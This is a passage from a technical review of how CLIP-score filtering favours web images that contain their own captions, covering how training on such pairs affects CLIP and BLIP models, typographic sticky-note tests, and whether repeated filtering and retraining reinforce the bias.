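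The samples chosen by score drop do give a minimum for the share of their pairs that would have failed the 0.28 threshold with their text painted over. Pairs that lost at least 0.2 had originally averaged 0.360. To lose that much and still pass, a pair needs an original score of at least 0.48. Because no pair started below 0.28 and the average was only 0.08 above it, at most 0.08/0.2, or 40%, could have started that high, so at least 60% would have failed. The same calculation gives a minimum of 29% for pairs that lost at least 0.1, which had averaged 0.351. The true shares are probably much higher, because reaching these limits would require many pairs to have scored exactly 0.28.

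Lin and colleagues found enough pairs with score drops of at least 0.2 to fill a training set of 12 million. At least seven million pairs in LAION-2B would therefore have failed the threshold with their text painted over. In some of them, the paint may have covered so much of the image that little else was left to match. Seven million is only about 0.4% of the images they examined. The true number could be many times larger, but we can't tell how much larger from these samples.

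Using only pairs that passed the threshold can also inflate the average score drop. Imagine two raw pairs that would each score 0.25 without the writing in their images. The writing adds 0.04 to the first and 0.01 to the second, so only the first enters LAION. Pairs that gain a lot from their writing are then overrepresented, which makes the average drop larger than in the raw pool. The drop per image is similar in CC12M, which suggests that this distortion is small, although CC12M was also filtered, by its own rules.

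Some evidence comes from pairs that had not yet been filtered by CLIP score. In *The Devil is in the Details*, Yu, Tian and colleagues (2023) mirrored images from CommonPool. OpenAI did not train CLIP on mirrored images, so CLIP reads reversed writing poorly, while most objects look much the same either way round. One image, captioned "Disney Fantasy deck plan — CruiseMapper", had a CLIP score of 0.401 normally and 0.079 when mirrored. Another, captioned "BLUES: Summer Licks by Various Artists", fell from 0.402 to 0.152.

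Yu and colleagues print six such examples, with normal scores between 0.401 and 0.478 and mirrored scores between 0.079 and 0.173. The mirrored scores come from ViT-L/14, whose cutoff for the top 30% of CommonPool is 0.243. At that cutoff, all six would pass normally and fail when mirrored. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the gap, so the examples show that some raw pairs need readable text to pass, but not how many. Abbas, Rusak and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Pruning of Web-Scale Datasets Based on Complexity of Concept Clusters*, remark more generally that the images removed by text-spotting filters tend to have high CLIP scores.

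*T-MARS* comes closest to counting the images that pass the filter because they contain their caption. It painted over the text in the images of a 128-million-pair version of CommonPool and kept the pairs whose CLIP score was still at least 0.281, which left 25 million. Ordinary filtering for the top 30% by CLIP score, using ViT-L/14, leaves 38 million.

If the researchers scored the painted images with ViT-B/32, the two numbers are roughly comparable, because 0.281 is that model's cutoff for the top 30%. Painting would then have reduced the number of passing pairs by 13 million, or about a third. If they used ViT-L/14, whose cutoff is lower, the stricter threshold could explain some or all of the difference. The comparison also has no control with random patches painted over, and the paint covered all writing, including text unrelated to the caption. We therefore can't conclude that a third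 of the pairs in a filtered dataset passed because they contained their captions.

A proper test would take the rendered-caption pairs from a random sample of CommonPool and score each pair three times with ViT-B/32: unaltered, with the caption words painted over, and with random patches of the same size painted over. The threshold would have to stay at 0.28, since a top-30% cutoff would move as the scores changed. The test would count the pairs that passed unaltered but failed with the words covered, and compare that count with the number that failed with random patches covered. People would also need to check a few hundred images by hand to estimate how much text the software had missed.

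Simply comparing the pass rates of pairs with and without matching text could mislead. Some raw captions are just file names, such as the "IMG_2187.jpg" that Gadre and colleagues found attached to a picture of a bicycle. Such captions rarely appear in their images, and the pairs usually fail the filter. They therefore lower the pass rate of the group without matching text, which makes matching text seem to help more than it does. Language could have a similar effect. Hong and colleagues found that 48% of pairs with English captions passed, compared with 30% overall, and text-reading software may find more matches in English than in other languages.

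Pass rates also depend on the type of website. In the same study, stock-photo sites had some of the highest pass rates, as did Teachers Pay Teachers, a marketplace whose images are often worksheets. The worksheets may pass because CLIP can read them, but sellers on such sites may also write unusually accurate captions. Painting over the words avoids these problems because CLIP then scores the same image with and without its words, against the same caption.

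## What models learn from training on these images

CLIP score does not measure how much a model can learn from an image-caption pair. In LAION-2B, images with writing have a higher average score than images without it, but when Lin and colleagues trained new CLIP models from scratch on each kind of image, the images with writing produced far worse models.

### Training with and without writing

The researchers drew three sets of 12 million pairs from LAION-2B: a random sample, pairs in which DeepSolo detected no writing in the image, and pairs in which it detected some. They trained on each set with the OpenCLIP code and the same settings, so only the data differed. They did this with two image encoders, ViT-B and ResNet-50, an older type of network that scans an image with small filters. They also ran smaller versions with 3 million pairs.

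They then tested every model on DataComp's 38 tasks without further training. Most are classification tasks like ImageNet, and a few are retrieval tasks, in which the model has to find the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption.

| Training set (12 million pairs) | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Retrieval, ResNet-50 | All 38 tasks, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ViT-B | All 38 tasks, ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
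| Random sample | 36.0% | 35.4% | 35.4% | 31.4% | 35.1% |
| No writing | 40.9% | 36.1% | 37.2% | 37.0% | 36.4% |
| Writing in every image | 12.9% | 19.2% | 21.8% | 12.9% | 22.5% |

A ResNet-50 trained on 3 million pairs reached 20.4% accuracy on ImageNet when the pairs were a random sample, 22.8% when no image contained writing, and 7.1% when every image did. The network learned more about ImageNet's objects from 3 million images without writing than from 12 million with writing.

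Leaving out the writing raised ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy by 4.9 points, but its average over all 38 tasks by only 1.8. ImageNet mostly requires recognising objects and animals, so we would expect the largest gain there. Models that were better at text spotting did better on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The researchers report one result per training set, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

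### Writing that matches the caption

These runs don't show whether the problem comes from the writing itself or from its match with the caption. To separate the two, Lin and colleagues used only images that contain writing and sorted them by caption overlap rate. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for ResNet-50. The 12-million-pair results come from the longer version of their paper.

| Caption overlap rate | 3 million pairs | 12 million pairs |
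|---|---|---|
| 0 (writing, but no shared word) | 19.3% | 34.9% |
| At least 0.3 | 3.1% | 5.5% |
| At least 0.5 | 2.1% | 3.7% |
| At least 0.8 | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| 1 (every caption word in the image) | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| Random sample, for comparison | 20.4% | 36.0% |

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so guessing would give 0.1% accuracy. The images with no shared word produced a model almost as good as the random sample did. They would also have produced a poor model if writing were harmful in itself, perhaps because it covers objects or appears mostly in advertisements.

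The training loss may explain why a match between the caption and the text in the image would matter. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the right caption among those in the batch. The derivative of the loss with respect to the right pair's logit (its similarity divided by the temperature) is p − 1. When p is 0.5, training pushes the pair's vectors together with a strength of 0.5. If the network learns to read the title on a book cover and p rises to 0.99, the push shrinks to 0.01. That leaves little gradient to teach the network what the rest of the cover shows.

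Training on pairs whose image and caption share words can also make a model worse. Going by the proportions in LAION-2B, about 4.7 million of the 12 million images with writing had no word in common with their captions. ResNet-50 reached 19.3% when it trained on 3 million pairs of that kind but only 12.9% on all 12 million, so adding the other 7.3 million seems to have made it worse. ViT-B did about equally well on the two sets, at 13.2% and 12.9%, although the larger set contained more pairs without shared words.

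In a random sample, where they make up only a third of the pairs, they seem to do neither harm nor good. We can estimate this from the sets without writing, in which ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 22.8% at 3 million pairs to 40.9% at 12 million, or about 9 points per doubling. A random sample of 12 million contains about 8 million pairs with no shared word. If only those pairs counted, accuracy would be

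22.8 + 9.05 × log₂(8/3) ≈ 35.6%

The actual figure was 36.0%. The same calculation for ViT-B gives 30.9%, against an actual 31.4%. This interpolation is rough and treats images with unrelated writing as equal to images with none, but it suggests that the set without writing did better mainly because useful pairs had replaced useless ones.

### Other differences between the sets

Lin and colleagues note that captions get shorter as the overlap rate rises, since an image can more easily contain all of a two-word caption than all of a twenty-word one. A model may also learn less about pictures from short captions, but this probably doesn't explain most of the fall in accuracy. Accuracy had already dropped to 3.1% in the set with an overlap rate of at least 0.3, which a ten-word caption can enter with only three matching words.

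The images may also be less varied. If a set consists mostly of book covers, posters and slogans, it will contain few of the subjects in ImageNet, such as dogs, birds and vehicles, and a model trained on it would do badly on ImageNet even if it never learned to read. Lin and colleagues did not match the sets by subject.

LAION's own filter may also exaggerate the gap between 19.3% and 1.2%. Images containing words from their captions could pass the filter with less relevant pictures, while those sharing no words with their captions had to pass mainly on their pictures. The set with no shared words may therefore contain pictures that match their captions unusually well.

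Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison of images with and without writing on CC12M, which was not filtered with CLIP. A ResNet-50 trained on 3 million pairs reached 20.5% accuracy on ImageNet when the pairs were a random sample, 20.6% when none of the images contained writing, and 16.1% when all of them did. The drop from the random sample to images with writing was 4.4 points, compared with 13.3 in LAION-2B.

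That is consistent with overlap between image text and captions causing the harm, because the text in CC12M images covers a smaller share of the captions. It is equally consistent with CLIP filtering causing the harm, because CC12M was not filtered with a CLIP threshold, which can admit images with little relevant visual content because of the text in them. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing datasets with the same overlap but different amounts of relevant visual content.

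### Adding one kind of pair at a time

*T-MARS* describes an experiment that comes close to this. The researchers made their own pairs from ImageNet-Captions, a set of ImageNet photographs with their original titles and other text. For each run, they added a varying number of one kind of pair to 180,000 unaltered pairs and trained a ViT-B/32 image encoder from scratch for 600 steps. They tested it on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, and averaged the results over three runs.

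To make pairs without a relevant picture, they replaced the photograph with a random image from another collection. They left some of these images unchanged, which amounts to giving them a wrong label, and printed the original photograph's title on the others. To make pairs with a relevant picture, they kept the photograph and either left it unchanged or printed text on it, using its own title or the first four words of an unrelated LAION caption.

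| Added pairs | Change in accuracy per million pairs |
|---|---|
| Unrelated image with the caption's title printed on it | −0.89 |
| Unrelated image, no printed text | −0.80 |
| Right image with the caption's title printed on it | +0.27 |
| Right image with unrelated words printed on it | +0.24 |
| Right image, no printed text | +0.23 |

Accuracy here must be a fraction between 0 and 1, since the effects would otherwise be too small to measure. Adding all 90,000 pairs of a harmful kind would lower accuracy by about 8 percentage points if the title was printed on the image, and by about 7 if it was not. Adding the 180,000 pairs with the right image would raise accuracy by between 4 and 5 points, depending on the kind.

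Based on these figures, a pair's value for training depends on whether the picture fits the caption. Printing the caption in the image doesn't make an unrelated picture useful or a relevant one less useful. In the hand-sorted sample of 500 LAION pairs, about half of the images with text matching the caption also had visual content that matched it, so discarding every image with matching text would lose many useful pairs.

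The harm comes partly from lost training time. Each run processed about 614,000 pairs, counting repeats (600 steps of 1,024 pairs), regardless of the size of the set, so every useless pair took the place of a repeat of a useful one.

These models may also have trained too briefly to learn to read. Park, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*, found that CLIP models trained on DataComp-1B began to read captions printed in images only after about 200 million training samples, more than 300 times as many as these models saw. If a model can't read, printing a title on an unrelated image only adds meaningless marks to a mislabelled image, so we would expect similar figures, as with −0.89 and −0.80.

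To encourage the models to read, T-MARS included 90,000 unrelated images with printed titles in the starting set for the runs with relevant pictures. Without these images, the models easily ignored the text. T-MARS also used a text encoder already trained on language, and the titles of ImageNet photographs probably repeat many of the same words, which would make some of them easier to learn. But the protocol describes no test of whether the models could read the text, so the claim that matching text is harmless on a relevant picture remains unproven for models that train long enough to use the text as a shortcut.

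### Higher scores, worse models

Lin and colleagues also sorted the images a third way, by how much each image's CLIP score, the score the filter uses, dropped when they painted over all the writing in it.

| Score drop on text removal | Average original CLIP score | ImageNet, 3 million pairs | ImageNet, 12 million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 (score rose) | 0.319 | 18.1% | 32.7% |
| At least 0 | 0.339 | 12.6% | 24.5% |
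| At least 0.1 | 0.351 | 4.1% | 7.8% |
| At least 0.2 | 0.360 | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| At least 0.3 | 0.376 | 0.9% | 1.6% |

These results are again for ResNet-50. The original table for the 12-million-pair runs has "3M" in its heading, but it appears among the larger runs and its accuracies are correspondingly higher.

Across the five sets, the higher the average CLIP score, the less useful the set was for training. With the writing painted over, the last set's average score is at most 0.076 (0.376 − 0.3), far below the threshold of 0.28. The paint may have hidden most of the picture in some of these images, but in the others, little besides the lettering can have matched the caption.

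The pattern was the same when the researchers painted over only the words that also appeared in the caption, but accuracy was even lower. Models trained on pairs whose CLIP score fell by at least 0.1 after this change reached 1.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 4.1% for pairs whose score fell that much when the researchers removed all the writing.

Filtering by CLIP score can still improve a dataset. Gadre and colleagues found that keeping only the highest-scoring pairs in CommonPool improved ImageNet accuracy. Many captions in a raw pool have nothing to do with their images, and CLIP scores are good for identifying them. LAION's threshold had already removed most of these mismatched pairs before Lin and colleagues drew their sets. Among the remaining images with writing, a higher score often meant only that CLIP could read more of the caption in the image.

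### Which images teach a model to read

To measure text spotting, Lin and colleagues gave each new model the same images of single words on blank backgrounds that they had used to test OpenAI CLIP, and averaged the scores between each image and its word. They also scored two million real LAION pairs. Half had no writing in the image, and half had scores that fell by at least 0.2 when the caption words were painted over.

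Training on images with writing made the models better at spotting text, most clearly in the CC12M runs. ResNet-50's average score on the single words was 0.121 after training on images without writing, 0.186 after training on a random sample, and 0.220 after training only on images with writing. The corresponding scores for ViT-B were 0.096, 0.127 and 0.148.

Models trained on images that contained every word of their captions were no better at spotting text than models trained on images with a lower rate of overlap. Lin and colleagues suggest this is because captions that appear in full tend to be shorter. An image that shows the whole of a two-word caption has an overlap rate of 1 but gives the model only two words to learn from, while the "Best Sheep Trainer Alive" mug gives it four with a rate of only 4/7.

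Training on sets chosen by score drop produced the strongest text spotting, probably because a score drop occurs only if a CLIP model was already using the words, so it identifies lettering that a CLIP model can learn from. The overlap rate counts any word that DeepSolo can find, including small print that may become illegible when training shrinks the image to 224 by 224 pixels.

On real images, models trained on more images that contained their own captions gave higher scores to captions that repeated text in the image, and lower scores to the captions of images without text.

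Models trained on an ordinary mixture of images start to read printed text later than they start to recognise objects. Park and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 models on DataComp-1B and tested them at 32 points during training with 3,000 captions, each printed in a computer-generated image. ImageNet accuracy rose steadily from the beginning, but the models abruptly became able to match the printed words to the right caption at around 200 million samples, in both 256-million-sample and 1.28-billion-sample runs. At about the same point, they began to score a caption higher with an image of its own words than with a picture of the scene it described.

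The researchers then tested 114 publicly available CLIP models with various designs and training sets. The ability to read appeared among those with ImageNet accuracy of about 40% or more. Models with more training or better data tend to improve at both reading and ImageNet classification, so this does not show that a model given a fixed amount of training can learn to read without getting worse at classification. The 40% level is not a general requirement either, because Lin and colleagues' models learned to spot single words at much lower accuracy when all their images contained writing.

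A model can also match a printed caption to its text without linking it to the scene it describes. Park and colleagues' models matched over 70% of images of printed captions, such as "person standing in the library", to the right text, but fewer than 10% to a picture of the scene. A larger model, ViT-L/16, matched about 20% to the right picture.

### What reading is worth

Many tasks need both skills. A model that describes a street has to read the signs, and a brand is often recognisable only by its name. To see how the same training sets affect such tasks, Lin and colleagues trained BLIP, a model that can write captions and answer questions as well as match images with text. They used sets of 3 million pairs, then fine-tuned the model for each task.

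The table shows two tasks that require reading and two that mostly don't. In TextVQA, the model answers questions about writing in photographs, and in TextCaps, it writes captions that mention the writing. The captions are scored with CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions that people wrote and can exceed 100. The other two tasks are VQAv2, in which the model answers general questions about photographs, and COCO retrieval, in which it has to rank the right photograph first for a given caption.

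| Training set (3 million pairs) | TextVQA | TextCaps captioning | VQAv2 | COCO retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 15.4% | 53.7 | 71.1% | 48.9% |
| No writing | 13.7% | 41.5 | 71.2% | 50.0% |
| Writing, but no shared word | 14.0% | 44.6 | 71.1% | 49.6% |
| Writing in every image | 19.1% | 92.1 | 68.9% | 42.9% |
| Every caption word in the image | 18.5% | 91.3 | 66.2% | 33.6% |
| Score drop of at least 0.1 | 19.5% | 96.1 | 68.1% | 40.0% |
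| Score drop of at least 0.2 | 21.1% | 94.4 | 66.0% | 33.0% |
| Score drop of at least 0.3 | 18.4% | 91.1 | 64.2% | 26.6% |

BLIP learned to read text in images from pairs whose captions repeated words written in the image, the same pairs that hurt object recognition. Images whose writing shared no word with the caption did almost nothing to improve BLIP's reading.

Raising the minimum score drop from 0.2 to 0.3 lowered the results on all four tasks, including the two that require reading. Even the best of these models answered only about a fifth of the TextVQA questions correctly, so the figures are more useful for comparing training sets than for predicting what a model trained on far more data could do.

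The losses are also milder than in the CLIP runs. Training on images that contained their whole caption lowered BLIP's VQAv2 score by about 5 points, but reduced ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 20.4% to 1.2%. One likely reason is that BLIP was fine-tuned on photographs for each task and could learn some of what it had missed, whereas the CLIP models had to classify ImageNet images using only what they had learned from the web pairs. Developers who fine-tune may therefore see smaller losses from these images than the CLIP results suggest.

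More recent work makes a stronger case for keeping images that contain writing. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* describes image encoders with two billion parameters, trained on MetaCLIP images without their captions. The researchers trained one on all the images, one on the half that contained writing, and one on the small fraction that showed charts, tables or documents. Each encoder processed two billion images, including repeats from the smaller sets. The researchers then connected the encoders to a language model and asked it questions about pictures.

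On questions that required reading text and charts, average accuracy was 26.8% for the encoder trained on all the images, 33.2% for the one trained only on images containing writing, and 40.4% for the one trained only on charts and documents. A CLIP model of the same size, trained on the full set with its captions, reached 36.1%. On questions that depended mainly on visual detail, the two encoders trained on the smaller sets scored less than a point lower than the one trained on all the images. On general questions, the encoder trained on charts and documents scored 2.1 points lower.

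These encoders never saw a caption, so the experiment tests only the effect of writing in the images. The result is consistent with Lin and colleagues' finding that writing does little damage when it doesn't match the caption, and it shows that a model can learn useful features of text without such a match. The experiment doesn't establish how many rendered-caption pairs a CLIP model should see. Lin and colleagues trained a CLIP model on 100 million pairs without detected writing, but they had no set of that size with the writing left in for comparison.

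Hufe and colleagues switched off the attention heads that CLIP uses to read text and found little effect on its recognition of photographs. Across several image collections, accuracy mostly changed by less than a percentage point, and the largest loss was 1.7 points, on types of aircraft. This suggests that reading text and recognising objects are partly separable once a model has learned both, even if they compete during training.

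In *Where Vision Becomes Text*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) looked for such interference in five newer models that answer questions about images. They recorded how each model's internal activity changed when they painted over the writing in a picture, then suppressed the main directions of that change. In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-4B, one such intervention raised object-counting accuracy from 91.4% to 98.3%. Switching off the 93 attention heads that focused most on text raised accuracy by 5 points, while switching off 93 random heads lowered it by almost 7.

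The results for the other models were less favourable. In Microsoft's Phi-4, suppressing the text signal improved counting by 4.3 points but lowered accuracy on spatial questions from 62.2% to 49.0%. In InternVL, every ability the researchers tested got worse. Even the gain in Qwen3-VL-4B may be somewhat overstated, since it was the best counting result among twelve settings they compared on the same test.

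## Whether filtering and retraining reinforce each other

A CLIP model trained on filtered web data can be used to filter other datasets. Suppose training on LAION made OpenCLIP more sensitive to writing in images than OpenAI CLIP, the model used to filter LAION. If curators then filtered the next dataset with OpenCLIP, they would get even more images that contain their own captions, and a model trained on those might be more sensitive still.

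Soon after LAION-400M was released, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) criticised this circularity in *Multimodal datasets*, describing "the obvious data-incest issue" in using CLIP to filter data for models like CLIP. They gave it only half a sentence and spent longer on a related problem, that the filter's mistaken associations would carry over into the data. In one of their examples, CLIP gave a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins a score of 0.28 with a caption calling her an astronaut, and 0.31 with one calling her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit. Only the false caption would pass LAION-400M's threshold of 0.3.

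That example involves a single round of filtering. In a loop, the new model must also have the flaw more strongly than the old one, and someone must use it as a filter. For embedded text, the steps are these:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP gives a pair a higher score if the image shows words of the caption | Measured, by painting over the words |
| Filtering therefore raises the share of rendered-caption pairs | Likely, but nobody has counted them before and after filtering |
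| Training on the filtered data makes a new model more sensitive to writing | Measured for two filters, with mixed results |
| As a filter, the new model favours rendered-caption pairs more than OpenAI CLIP did | Not measured |
| Curators use the new model to select the next dataset | Rare so far |

### Scores for single words

Lin and colleagues tested five models on images of single words on blank backgrounds, and this test is the usual evidence that OpenCLIP reads text better than OpenAI CLIP.

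| Model | Training pairs | Average score | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 400 million, WebImageText | 0.317 | 63.3% |
| OpenCLIP | 2 billion, LAION-2B | 0.368 | 66.6% |
| DataComp, medium | 128 million, unfiltered | 0.268 | 17.6% |
| DataComp, large | 1.28 billion, unfiltered | 0.338 | 45.9% |
| Lin and colleagues' own | 107 million from LAION-2B, no detected writing | 0.163 | 52.6% |

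OpenCLIP's average is 0.051 higher than OpenAI CLIP's, as we would expect if filtering and retraining reinforced each other. But OpenCLIP also had five times as many training pairs, so scale could account for some or all of its lead. The model trained on 1.28 billion unfiltered pairs also scored higher than OpenAI CLIP, even though no CLIP model had selected its data. Between the two unfiltered models, the score rose by 0.070 as the data grew tenfold, although the model trained on more data also had a more detailed image encoder.

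The model with the lowest score was trained on CLIP-filtered data. Lin and colleagues first removed every image in which they detected writing, then kept only pairs that OpenAI CLIP scored above 0.3, a stricter threshold than LAION-2B's. They also required a minimum score for visual appeal and removed duplicates. CLIP filtering therefore doesn't make the next model good at spotting text if the images available to the filter contain hardly any text.

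These averages are hard to compare because the test has no control. It measures each model's score for the right word but not for a wrong one, and some models give higher cosines than others to all pairs. A model that can't read could still have a fairly high average if its vectors for pages of lettering and for short captions happened to be close together.

The medium DataComp model may be such a case. For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed objects next to sticky notes with misleading handwritten words, such as "taxi" beside a clock. They tested whether a CLIP model matched each of 1,162 photographs to the object's name or to the word on the note. As a control, they covered the word with the note's colour.

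A model trained on the 128 million unfiltered pairs chose the object in 88.1% of the photographs with blank notes and 89.8% of those with misleading words. Replacing the handwriting with printed words made no difference either. The words had no measurable influence on this model, so its average of 0.268 on the single-word test probably reflects something other than reading. This lack of influence agrees with Park and colleagues' finding that models began to read captions only after about 200 million training samples.

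Larger models trained on unfiltered data are sensitive to writing in images. Misleading notes lowered accuracy by 9 points with 1.28 billion training pairs and by 25 points with 12.8 billion. The image encoders also differed between sizes, so the amount of data may not explain the whole increase. None of these models was trained on CLIP-filtered data, so strong sensitivity to writing can develop without CLIP filtering.

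### One pool, several filters

Isolating the effect of filtering requires models that differ only in how their training data was selected. Westerhoff and colleagues tested several such models, which the DataComp team had trained on selections from CommonPool. In each column pair below, the models have the same architecture and processed the same number of training samples. The figures are the percentages of photographs in which the model chose the object.

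| Selection from CommonPool | 1.28 billion pairs, blank notes | 1.28 billion pairs, misleading notes | 12.8 billion pairs, blank notes | 12.8 billion pairs, misleading notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98.0% | 88.7% | 99.5% | 74.7% |
| Imitation of LAION-2B's filter | 97.6% | 79.2% | 99.4% | 74.9% |
| Highest scores from OpenAI's ViT-L/14 | 98.5% | 71.2% | 99.5% | 57.6% |

Selecting pairs by their ViT-L/14 score lowered accuracy on the misleading notes by about 17 points at both sizes. With 1,162 photographs, the margin of sampling error on each figure is two or three points. Each row comes from one training run per size, but the gap also appears with printed words and in two other collections of photographs. These results are the best evidence that CLIP-score filtering makes models trained on the filtered data more sensitive to writing in images.

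Gadre and colleagues imitated LAION-2B's filter with a CLIP-score threshold and a language detector that kept only English captions. This filter had a less consistent effect. It lowered accuracy by 9.5 points in the smaller pool. In the larger pool, it lowered accuracy from 68.6% to 59.1% with printed words but made no difference with handwritten notes.

The two filters used different OpenAI models. ViT-L/14 is easier to mislead than ViT-B/32, the model behind LAION's filter. In the sticky-note photographs, ViT-L/14 identified the object 40.1% of the time and ViT-B/32 60.8%. The more easily misled filter also produced more easily misled models, as a loop would require. But the filters also differed in language and strictness, with the LAION imitation keeping about a tenth of the pool and the ViT-L/14 filter 30%, so we can't attribute the difference between the resulting models to how well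 each filter reads text in images.

Filtering might also increase reading indirectly, by removing captions that have nothing to do with their images. A model trained on cleaner data may learn everything sooner, including reading. This can't be the whole explanation, because better data did not always make models more sensitive to writing. The model trained on the DataComp team's best selection from the smaller pool reached 63.1% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 55.3% for the LAION imitation. On the misleading notes, the two were almost equal, at 80.1% and 79.2%.

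The released models show the opposite result from the single-word test. With the ViT-L/14 architecture, OpenAI CLIP chose the object in 40.1% of the photographs with misleading notes, and OpenCLIP trained on LAION-2B did so in 62.5%. With ViT-B/32, the figures were 60.8% and 74.7%. If each generation were easier to mislead than the one that selected its data, OpenCLIP should have done worse than OpenAI CLIP.

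A ViT-B/16 model trained on 400 million pairs from MetaCLIP, the search-query dataset, was also easier to mislead with writing than its LAION-400M counterpart. It chose the object in 58.7% of photographs, compared with about 69% for the LAION model. Something about the search-query data, or about how these models were trained, seems to make them strongly sensitive to writing even without a CLIP filter.

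The two tests can give different results because the single-word images contain no object, while the sticky-note images show an object with a conflicting word. A model could read better than its predecessor and still be harder to mislead if its object recognition had improved even more.

Neither test measures how strongly a filter favours rendered-caption pairs. That strength depends on how much matching words raise a pair's score relative to the spread of scores in the raw pool. For example, a 0.04 increase can lift many more pairs into the top 30% when scores are tightly clustered than when they are spread out.

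### Three generations with invented numbers

In a single round, filtering multiplies the odds of rendered-caption pairs by the ratio of their pass rate to that of other pairs. Multiplying these ratios over several generations would be a mistake if each filter selects from a fresh crawl of the web rather than from the previous dataset. Let p be the share of rendered-caption pairs in the raw pool, and rₜ the ratio of pass rates for the filter in generation t. Then

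odds in dataset t = p/(1 − p) × rₜ

The previous dataset appears in this formula only through rₜ, because it affects what the new filter has learned.

Suppose that every crawl gives 10,000 pairs, of which 1,500 are rendered-caption pairs, and that every filter passes 10% of the other 8,500. The first filter, standing in for OpenAI CLIP, has a ratio of 3, so it passes 30% of the rendered-caption pairs. For later filters, we need a rule that connects the ratio to the training data. We'll invent one:

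ratio = 2 + 4 × share of rendered-caption pairs in the filter's training data

Rendered-caption pairs make up 450 of the 1,300 pairs in the first dataset, or 34.6%. A model trained on it would have a ratio of 2 + 4 × 0.346, or 3.38.

| Generation | Ratio of pass rates | Rendered-caption pairs kept | Other pairs kept | Share of rendered-caption pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 450 | 850 | 34.6% |
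| 2 | 3.38 | 508 | 850 | 37.4% |
| 3 | 3.50 | 524 | 850 | 38.1% |

The share of images that contain their own caption rises by 2.8 points in the second generation and by 0.7 in the third. With more generations, it would level off at about 38.4%. Filtering and retraining reinforce each other here, but most of the increase over the raw pool's 15% comes from the first filter.

Whether the share levels off depends on how strongly the ratio responds to the training data. If q is the share at which the process settles and k is the multiplier in our rule, here 4, then a small increase in one dataset's share raises the next one's by this fraction of the increase:

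k × p/(1 − p) × (1 − q)² = 4 × 0.176 × 0.616² ≈ 0.27

Since the result is below 1, each increase is smaller than the last. Small increases would grow from one generation to the next only if the ratio responded almost four times as strongly. Nobody has measured this response in real CLIP models.

The share in this example cannot exceed 64%, because even if a filter passed all 1,500 rendered-caption pairs, 850 others would remain. A filter that kept a fixed percentage of the pool would not have this limit, because rendered-caption pairs that moved up the ranking would push other pairs out. Curators who set a percentage, as the DataComp team did, could therefore get a larger increase than those who set a threshold.

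The process is different for models trained on their own outputs, because each generation learns from images or text that the previous one produced. Errors can then accumulate until the outputs become useless, which researchers call model collapse. If our filters selected from the previous dataset instead of a new crawl, and each again favoured rendered-caption pairs by three to one, their share would climb from 35% to 61% and then 83%.

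When each round of filtering starts from a fresh crawl, a pair that one filter rejects can still pass the next. This protection would weaken if people posted many images made by generators trained on the filtered data, because p could then change from one generation to the next.

### Repeated filtering in practice

Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment to this calculation in *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*. They trained a CLIP model on 11.49 million unfiltered pairs from CommonPool, used it to select the 30% with the highest scores, and trained a new model from scratch on those. They repeated this until they had four models. They selected from the whole pool each time, so a pair rejected in one round could return in the next.

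Average performance on DataComp's 38 tasks rose from 13.5% for the first model to 14.6%, 15.4% and 15.6% for the next three. The last increase is within the variation between training runs. A model trained on pairs selected by OpenAI CLIP reached 15.8%, so the home-made filters ended up almost as good as OpenAI's by this measure.

The gains shrank from round to round, but this doesn't show that a preference for rendered-caption pairs would also level off. Nicolicioiu and colleagues did not count such pairs or test whether their models could read text in images. The models probably couldn't, as each was trained on only 12.8 million samples. In the sticky-note test, a DataComp model trained on that many samples from the same unfiltered pool lost less than half a point when the notes had misleading words.

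Nicolicioiu and colleagues warn that a model selecting its own training data could end up with a "self-confirming set of samples and views". Their main method therefore trains on the whole pool and gives the selected pairs double weight. In our first generation, this would add the 1,300 selected pairs to the original 10,000. Rendered-caption pairs would then make up 1,950 of 11,300, or 17%, instead of 35%. The researchers expect mixing to reduce the problem but not to remove it.

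Curators of large public datasets have mostly avoided the loop by continuing to filter with OpenAI's CLIP models. In our calculation, LAION-400M, LAION-5B and DataComp-1B all count as first-generation datasets, even though they were released one after another.

There has also been little reason to switch filters. In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) considered whether better CLIP models would select better data, which could then train still better models. They used various CLIP models to filter the same pool of 128 million pairs and trained a new model on each selection. A filter's ImageNet accuracy did not predict the accuracy of the model trained on its selection. One filter with 30% lower ImageNet performance than OpenAI's models worked just as well.

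Fang and colleagues found that the quality of a filter's training data mattered more than the filter's ImageNet accuracy. When they replaced even a small part of a clean training set with unfiltered web pairs, the resulting model was a much worse filter. OpenCLIP's higher ImageNet accuracy is therefore not enough to make it a better filter than OpenAI CLIP. This is consistent with the steady gains in Nicolicioiu and colleagues' experiment, where every filter came from the same pool and training recipe.

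*SkyScript* (2023), which describes a dataset of captioned satellite and aerial images, also tested a filter trained on LAION data. The filter was a CLIP model trained further on the remote-sensing images in LAION-2B and used to remove poorly matched pairs. The resulting data produced slightly better scene classification than data filtered with the original CLIP. Aerial images rarely show their captions, so this result is weak evidence about embedded text.

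No published experiment seems to have followed rendered-caption pairs through two generations of filtering. The missing step could be measured with existing models. Researchers could select the top 30% of a random CommonPool sample once with OpenAI CLIP and once with OpenCLIP. For each selection, the ratio of the pass rate for rendered-caption pairs to the pass rate for other pairs would show which model favours rendered captions more. The DataComp models trained on filtered and unfiltered selections of the same pool would make a cleaner comparison, since they differ only in their training data.

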